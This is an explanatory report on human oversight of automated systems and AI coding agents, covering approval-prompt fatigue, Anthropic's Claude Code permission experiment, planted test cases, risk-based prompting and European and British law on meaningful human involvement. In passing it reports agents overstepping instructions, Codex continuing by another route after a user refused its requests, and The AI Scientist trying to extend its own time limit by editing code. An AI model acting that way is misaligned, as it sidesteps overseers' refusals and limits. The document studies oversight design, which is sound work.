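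People don't always adjust to a warning system's errors as expected, although in principle false alarms should weaken compliance and missed dangers should weaken reliance. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adapted to how informative the indicator was, but those whose indicator gave no information kept responding to it throughout. They found it especially hard to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging.

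Evidence from driving is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false collision warnings made drivers less compliant, and others in which compliance was similar whatever the rate of false alarms. In its own second experiment, participants ignored both fairly reliable and unreliable warnings. One of the studies it cites found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system also relied on it less, and so were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

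Discounting alarms because they have usually been false is different from habituation, in which a response weakens because the signal keeps recurring without consequence. An overseer who has worked out that 98 per cent of alarms are false can start responding again once the alarm improves, whereas a habituated overseer may no longer notice the alarm and so may miss the improvement. Both can develop from the same run of false alarms, and someone who only counts ignored alarms can't tell them apart.

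### The case for not complying

Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham introduced the compliance budget in 2008, drawing on interviews with employees about computer security. They argued that employees weigh the effort of following a rule against its benefits to themselves and their employer, and accept only a limited amount of effort that doesn't help with their own work. Once the rules require more than that, employees start looking for ways around them. An organisation should therefore treat its employees' willingness to comply as limited and use it for the rules that matter most.

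Suppose the payroll employee will spend 20 minutes a day on approval prompts and needs one minute to check a folder properly. If the agent sends 60 prompts a day, she can check 20 of them. A second confirmation screen that adds a minute to each check would reduce this to 10. A measure that makes each prompt safer can therefore increase the total risk over the day, unless she happens to save her effort for the most harmful deletions.

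Reading and obeying a warning takes effort as well as time. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004) notes that small type, low contrast and all-capitals text make a warning harder to read, and that people are unlikely to read long ones. Obeying a warning also tends to interfere with what the person was trying to do. The article adds that people are more likely to read a warning they find credible, and false alarms make warnings less credible.

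Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who reject security advice are often right to do so, because the effort of following it is worth more than what they lose to attacks. He estimated that if every user spent a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid fraudulent sites, the time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from such fraud. He also argued that nearly all the warnings users saw about websites' security certificates were false alarms. People who write such advice will keep adding to it if they ignore the time it takes users to follow it.

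Safety researchers make a related distinction between work as written in procedures and work as people do it. A procedure for deletions might require employees to open every folder, although some take ten minutes to load and the people who wrote the procedure never timed them. Staff adapt by opening only the unfamiliar ones. Output falls when employees follow every rule in a work-to-rule protest, which suggests that organisations depend on such adaptations. After a loss, an investigator who compares the employee's actions with the procedure will find a violation, but the same shortcut preceded thousands of harmless deletions. Staff can also wrongly conclude from that record that the shortcut is safe, because it may cause a disaster only once in ten years.

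The main objection to all these arguments is that the person who saves the effort may not be the one who suffers the loss. The earlier folder check, for example, was worthwhile for the company but not for the employee. In the Tempe crash, the operator relieved her own boredom while the pedestrian bore the risk. Herley's example mostly avoids this objection because he compares the total effort of all users with the total losses from fraud, so following the advice would leave society worse off. When one person saves the effort and another suffers the harm, non-compliance can be reasonable for the overseer and still be a failure of oversight.

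Punishing the overseer brings her incentives closer to everyone else's, but it doesn't give her more time. If she has 20 minutes for 60 prompts, the threat of punishment can change which ones she reads or make her take time from other important work.

### An experiment with one dangerous prompt

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running most of them. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts with an automated check for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why, drawing partly on the largest experiment so far on how people respond to such prompts.

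A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

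The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. The other two cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
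| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

If either the check or the tester could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943 commands (89.6 per cent), only about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands had fewer obvious signs of danger.

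Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check performed equally well throughout. Habituation would produce this decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least from the start. Habituation during the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may already have been habituated by other work.

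In the off-switch example with an inattentive overseer, waiting for her was worthwhile only if her hit rate was more than twice her false alarm rate. Claude Code's users refuse about 3 per cent of prompts overall. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they would have needed to catch more than 6 per cent of dangerous ones for waiting to be worthwhile. They caught 17 per cent early on but only 5 per cent later, which is below this threshold. The comparison is rough because it combines two groups of people, and real coding sessions contain far fewer bad actions than the off-switch example.

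The 13.6 per cent figure warrants caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial interest in showing that people could safely do without the prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. They also knew less about what a command might damage than developers know about their own systems. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check refused in this experiment, and a high hit rate is less informative without a false alarm rate. But only a very large bias could account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

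Anthropic made more modest claims in an earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A previous version of the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions (95 per cent interval roughly 9 to 30 per cent). Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which assumes that they would do so more carefully than the testers did.

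People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no software background and supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6 per cent of these 7. Unwanted actions were far more common than in Anthropic's study, and participants had only 18 prompts to review, all in plain language about everyday matters such as buying travel insurance.

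However, a higher proportion of unwanted actions doesn't seem to be enough to make people refuse them carefully. In a second group, an automated reviewer passed only ten actions on to the participants, including all seven unwanted ones, and people still approved the unwanted ones 46 per cent of the time. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since the action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

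A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Of the three options, "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, which left most decisions until the agent wanted to act. This group blocked about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, the lowest share of the three groups. Participants in all three groups still reported a high degree of control, so an overseer's sense of control is poor evidence that oversight works.

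### What an approval rate can show

In its August report, Anthropic also states that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The figure is weak evidence of that. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9 per cent of prompts. A user who approves 97 per cent could be careful and slightly overcautious, or refusing 3 per cent at random.

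The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting a task, so they are willing to say no. A plan describes the whole task in terms the user cares about, whereas a prompt may show one line of code whose effect the user has to work out. But plans may also deserve rejection more often, since developers can reasonably disagree about how to do a task, while few would object to listing the files in a folder. The difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't measure how much attention people pay to plans and prompts.

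Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts require more effort than people are willing to make. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and 48 per cent had a rule so broad that in practice it let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The product offers these options, so users broke no rule by choosing them. But the default design assumed that a person would decide about each command, so there is still a gap between work as written and work as done.

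Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what work.

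### Approving less and interrupting more

Someone who stops reading prompts may supervise in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

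Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead describes experienced users as not intervening much more often. Both descriptions fit, because the intervention rate rose by only four percentage points but nearly doubled.

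Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. The default settings steered new users towards approvals, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was therefore an unusually heavy user, and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean more protection, either. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a harmful command can finish before anyone reads it. Monitoring works best where people can undo mistakes. In a separate sample of agents built on Anthropic's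 models, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but an interruption may come too late for those.

### What developers say about their decisions

Usage data can't show why people approve. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). These are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are.

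Most respondents ration their attention sensibly. About 77 per cent look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent do so when a request is unexpected. But a third have become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request repeatedly. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and read nothing. Deadlines use up the compliance budget just as prompts do, so a designer who tests prompts on people with plenty of time won't see the effect.

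A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that carefulness in reviewing an agent's code doesn't carry over to approving its actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer can reread code after the agent has written it, but has to predict what a command will do before it runs. The command may also delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

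Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy per cent of them often did so for some type of action, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't heard of one. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. One explanation they consider is that informed developers watch the agent at work instead of closely reviewing actions before approving them. But among all respondents, only 34 per cent said they stepped in because of a risky command, while 65 per cent did so because the agent had misunderstood the task.

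Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. The objection about harm to others concerns such systems, and the higher stakes don't seem to have prompted more care. However, the survey can't establish why, and Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. They also discarded nearly two-thirds of submissions, many because of implausibly fast answers, so the remaining sample may not be typical.

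Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines, so a system that learns from people's decisions shouldn't treat them as evidence of a stable preference.

Refusals are also ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals. A refusal may mean "not this command" or "don't attempt this at all", and a prompt with two buttons doesn't let the overseer specify which. An overseer who finds that the agent works around refusals has less reason to read the next request.

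## Interfaces designed around real behaviour

Telling an overseer to read more carefully does little if she has 20 minutes for 60 prompts. A designer can instead accept that she will miss rare dangers, follow wrong advice and run short of attention, and change what the machine displays, when it prompts her and how much harm a mistake can do. Each change replaces one assumption about her behaviour with another, so the new design also needs testing on people.

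### Planting test cases among rare targets

An airport security officer may never see a real bomb on an X-ray screen. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The officer presses a button if she suspects a forbidden item. A message then shows whether she found a planted image or raised the alarm over a bag without one (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). Another message appears if she misses a planted image.

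Planting makes targets more common, and the signal detection formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. With 10 harmful deletions among 10,000, the payroll employee who minimises her total errors stops only one. If the company mixes in 300 fake requests to delete something important, and she can't tell them from real ones, the same rule leads her to stop about five of the ten. She also refuses about 42 harmless deletions, up from fewer than one, and spends time on the fake requests. The calculation assumes that missing a fake request matters to her as much as any other error, so the company needs to tell her when she misses one.

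Planted threat images also provide a measured detection rate for each officer. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. The program aimed to add a threat to 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers calculated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between officers' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 planted images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the average hit rate was below 90 per cent. The hit rate matters because scores hardly differ when nearly everyone finds nearly every planted image.

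A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues cite advice to reach at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. If r is the reliability with a given number of plants, then k times as many plants give

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This formula fitted the airport's data. It implies an officer needs about 170 plants for a reliability of 0.8 and about 390 for 0.9. If 3 per cent of the payroll employee's 60 daily requests were fake, she would take 11 weeks to see 100 of them and most of a working year to see 390.

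The scores also predicted how 474 of the officers did in covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real forbidden items through the checkpoint. Earlier evidence was weaker, with a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another. The usual score is only a hit rate, so an officer can raise it by pressing the button more often. Systems that insert whole recorded images, including some without a threat, can also measure false alarms.

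Officers may also learn to spot the planted images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 of them. The officers judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for threats added to a bag. If an overseer recognises a third of the planted images as fake and finds 60 per cent of the rest, her score will be 73 per cent, although she would find only 60 per cent of real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the method still works because most of the images looked realistic.

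A company could plant fake requests among an AI agent's approval prompts by copying a routine request and changing one important detail. Approving a fake request must do no harm, as in Anthropic's experiment.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make a person think before accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce a meal's carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In one design, people recorded their own choice before they saw the advice. In another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

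Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so forced reflection may do least for those most inclined to click through.

Recording a judgement first also means doing the whole task, which removes much of the reason for using the machine. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Without being told to, most started by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the system's, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

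The participants then designed their own interfaces. Two of the four groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers, so the overseer would act only to change a mark. This saves effort, but it changes the overseer's task from approving marks to monitoring them. An answer that nobody has read then looks the same as one that someone has checked and found correct.

Forced reflection is easier to justify for a few important decisions. For example, a judge might have to write down a provisional view of a case before seeing a risk score. In a stream of small decisions, a designer could require it for a random sample. The sample would also show how often the overseer disagrees with the machine when its advice hasn't influenced her.

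### Explanations and the effort of checking

Explaining an AI system's recommendations can increase over-reliance, even though seeing the system's reasons should help people spot the bad ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to classify book and beer reviews as positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI system was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice helped them, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because wrong answers can also come with plausible reasons.

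*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people decide whether engaging with an explanation is worth the effort. In five experiments with 731 participants, a simulated AI system suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. A larger payment for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

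This account fits the employee who skips a one-minute folder check because it would save her only 18 seconds on average. If the agent explains that nobody has opened the folder for a year, she has a reason to agree, but checking still takes a minute. A list of files that exist nowhere else might take ten seconds to read, which would make the check worthwhile. The list should come from the file system, since one written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

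Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how expressions of uncertainty affected 404 people who answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were right more often. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects. Expressions of uncertainty can help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

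Explanations of an agent's work can be very long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The record ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. An agent's own account of its reasoning can be shorter, but Passi and Singh warn that such accounts are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

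The primer draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its result was within the accepted range, but it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The researchers discovered this only by examining its procedure.

For another task, a researcher used a quick check that didn't depend on the agent's account. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two lines rising and falling in opposition. Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument supports this kind of easy check, but it can miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look right.

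### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they refuse single commands, so a plan may be a better place to ask for a decision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Most rarely watched an agent work, and concentrated on drafting a plan with it beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards. They also split large jobs into small ones, so that each change affected few files and was easier to test.

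Correcting an agent partway through was less effective. One developer said that an agent given new directions did not get back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. An hour spent on the plan may therefore prevent more mistakes than an hour spent watching, although these interviews didn't measure this.

Plan review relies on the agent doing what the plan describes. Several developers treated a good plan as evidence of good work, and some relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system called The AI Scientist, which tried to edit the code to extend the time limit when its experiments exceeded it, instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who had approved a plan to run the experiments within the limit would have had no reason to expect this.

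A program can enforce part of a plan. If an employee approves "delete the 2019 drafts", the program could give the agent access to that folder alone and require a new approval for anything else. This works only if the plan is specific, because a program can't determine which folders "tidy up the storage" includes. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often didn't know in advance how much detail an agent needed, and that specifying everything could take more effort than the agent saved.

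### Asking only about risky actions

A designer can also keep approval for single actions but ask about fewer of them. Suppose the payroll employee can check 20 of her 60 daily requests properly. If she picks them at random, she will check a third of the harmful ones on average. If a program ranks the requests by risk and its top 20 include 90 per cent of the harmful ones, she will check 90 per cent. The other 40 requests go ahead without anyone looking at them. The gain also depends on her checking the 20 properly, which isn't certain, since people in Yan's experiment still approved many unwanted actions from a shortened list.

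In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven wanted an agent to consult them at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Shukla and colleagues then built Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts how often it consults the developer. It first applies fixed rules, such as never changing a certain folder. A statistical model then scores each remaining action using 13 features, including the size of the change, its importance for security and the developer's earlier decisions about similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig proceeds silently, proceeds and leaves a note for later inspection, or waits for approval.

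The test used simulated developers and 11 file changes, and another AI model decided which changes called for a question. For a cautious developer, Hedwig asked six questions, covering all four changes that needed one. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences written into its instructions, asked about only two of the four but asked no unnecessary questions. For a permissive developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code none. Eleven changes are too few to show which design is safer, and simulated developers can't show how real ones would answer the questions.

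Hedwig's model learns from approvals, which is risky if people approve out of habit. The test automatically assigned a preference for fewer questions to any simulated developer who approved at least 90 per cent of actions. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of prompts, so a typical user would pass that threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Hedwig could then ask the least attentive users the fewest questions. Fixed rules limit the damage, because Hedwig applies them before it uses the learned score. Planted requests could also help, if the system reduced its questions only for users who refused them.

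### Making mistakes reversible

An approval prompt is less important if someone can undo the action. For example, a file-storage agent could move a folder to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting it. An employee then doesn't have to spot the payroll records in the folder in the few seconds before she clicks, because an accountant who finds them missing can restore them.

During the delay, the folder still takes up the disk space that a colleague is waiting for. The delay also helps only if someone notices within 30 days that the folder is missing, which may not happen if the company opens its payroll records only once a year. The holding period should therefore depend on how often people use the files.

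Requiring approval is easiest to justify for actions that can't be undone, such as making a payment or exposing a password, particularly if they are as rare as in Anthropic's sample of agent actions. Passi and Singh describe the general problem as deciding where "friction" belongs. They argue that oversight needs deliberate points at which people can inspect, redirect or stop an agent, but that an agent loses much of its value if people have to review everything. They also point out that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it.

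### Letting a program approve routine actions

If most approvals are routine, a second program can handle them. It examines each action the agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The program doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment it stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. If it refers only doubtful cases, a larger share of the actions the overseer sees will be harmful, which should make her more willing to refuse, although these cases may be the hardest to judge.

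This design also assumes that someone oversees the check. She will focus on actions it blocked by mistake, because colleagues complain about them, but a harmful action it allowed may go unnoticed for months. If she adjusts the check in response to complaints, she will gradually make it more permissive.

Inspecting a random sample of the allowed actions does little to correct this when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful and the check stops nine. If the overseer inspects 1 per cent of the allowed actions, she has about a 1 in 100 chance of seeing the one that got through.

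Planted cases are more useful here. The company can run 1,000 known dangerous actions through the check without using anyone's attention. If the check stops 890, its hit rate for actions of that kind is between about 87 and 91 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The company should also include harmless actions to measure false alarms, and repeat the test whenever the agent or the check changes. The result covers only dangers somebody thought to include, so a person still has to study real incidents and add new cases.

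### Keeping the work worth doing

Overseers also have to stay willing to do the job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors read conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and commented on the assistant's behaviour. There were 2,493 conversations, and each tutor had to review at least five a week, so the tutors could leave most of the conversations unread.

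In a workshop after six weeks, the tutors described the task as repetitive and said they didn't know whether their comments had any effect. The comments hadn't changed anything yet, because the lecturer wanted to establish their quality before using them. In the ninth week, the researchers used the comments once to revise the assistant's instructions. They also gave the tutors feedback on their comments and added features that let them filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues on a dedicated page and message students.

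The tutors most valued the filter, which let them concentrate on interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. But they still found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't create a sense of impact if the overseer's work rarely changes the system.

An interface also cannot determine what counts as a mistake. The tutors gave contradictory comments because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, and one tutor noticed that they had criticised opposite things in two conversations. A shared page can make such disagreements visible, but someone responsible for the assistant has to set the standard.

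The tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, without a comparison group, and the study examined their experience of the work rather than how many bad answers they caught. A more enjoyable interface could make oversight worse. In the grading workshops, some participants chose to check the answers that were easiest or most fun, which may not be the ones where a mistake would do the most harm. A designer could let overseers choose some of their cases and assign them the rest by risk or at random.

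## Legal duties of oversight and the authority to say no

An interface can give an overseer a "Refuse" button, but her employer decides whether she may use it, how long she has for each case and what happens to her after she refuses. European and British laws now regulate some of these decisions. The laws also contain models of human behaviour, because a lawmaker who requires a person to take part in a decision expects that person to contribute something to it.

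These laws mainly protect people affected by decisions, such as job applicants, rather than a company's files. Suppose the company with the file-storage agent also uses a program to score applicants, and an employee confirms each rejection it proposes.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit online. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

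The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person to the process. If any human involvement were enough, an employee could click "Confirm" 500 times in a morning and every rejection would count as a human decision. European data protection authorities rejected this reading in 2017 guidelines, which require meaningful involvement and "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

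The EU Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA supplied the scores and banks decided on the loans, so it could argue that it made no decisions. The court held that producing the score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it lacked the information (TLT, *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*).

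The judgment therefore depends on what lenders do with a score, and their formal power to ignore it is not enough. But frequent agreement, like the high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, doesn't prove that people agree without thinking. This may not matter much under Article 22, since a refused applicant needs an explanation from whoever calculated the score, however careful the lender was.

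Routine agreement with a system matters more when a regulator assesses a company's own reviewers. In 2019 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system's outputs and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed them. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that the ICO wanted reviewers to have the authority to override the system and to be confident that nobody would penalise them for it.

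In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers, as the French regulator reports in *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026). Uber's system deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low ratings, and the authority found that no human assessed these decisions. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A written policy of review is weak evidence of what reviewers did, so their records could be important on appeal.

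### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. They permit most significant automated decisions if the organisation informs the people affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

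The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person involved in a decision should:

- review it at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind it.

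This must happen for every decision, before the organisation applies it. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

That last point affects designs in which a program handles routine cases and refers only doubtful ones to a person. Such a design may catch more errors than a tired employee who looks at everything, but under the draft guidance each rejection that no person sees is solely automated. In Britain the company can usually accept this and provide the safeguards. In the EU it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, so it has a stronger reason to keep an employee clicking "Confirm" and call her involvement meaningful.

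The British Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who approves everything unread would fail the general test but pass this one, because she had the opportunity.

Practice seems to lag behind both the law and the guidance. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO examined the use of automated hiring tools with more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. In *AdTech 3.0*, a report of 13 November 2026, the ICO still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, but the code is unlikely to take effect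 before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The GDPR and the British Act contain rules that depend on whether a person took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies build and use "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Its fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The last column gives the assumption each item mainly depends on.

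| The overseer must be able to | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Attention |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Rationality |
| Interpret the output correctly | Rationality |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Compliance |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Attention and compliance |

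Every item describes an ability. A provider could meet the fourth by adding an "Override" button, even if the employee knows that her manager objects whenever she uses it. Article 26(2) makes authority the responsibility of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither provision mentions workload, performance targets or protection from reprisals, though a court could read some of these into "support".

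Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in camera footage by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This protects people from false identifications, but more true matches are missed. Suppose each person would accept a false match 20 per cent of the time and recognise a true match 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will accept a false match only 4 per cent of the time, but they will together confirm only 81 per cent of true matches.

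The calculation is optimistic, since two people looking at the same blurred image next to the same suggested name may well make the same mistake. The next section covers the evidence on second reviewers. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* also gives the December 2027 date.

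### A duty to make people aware of their bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain why the article names only automation bias, although overseers can also err by distrusting a good system.

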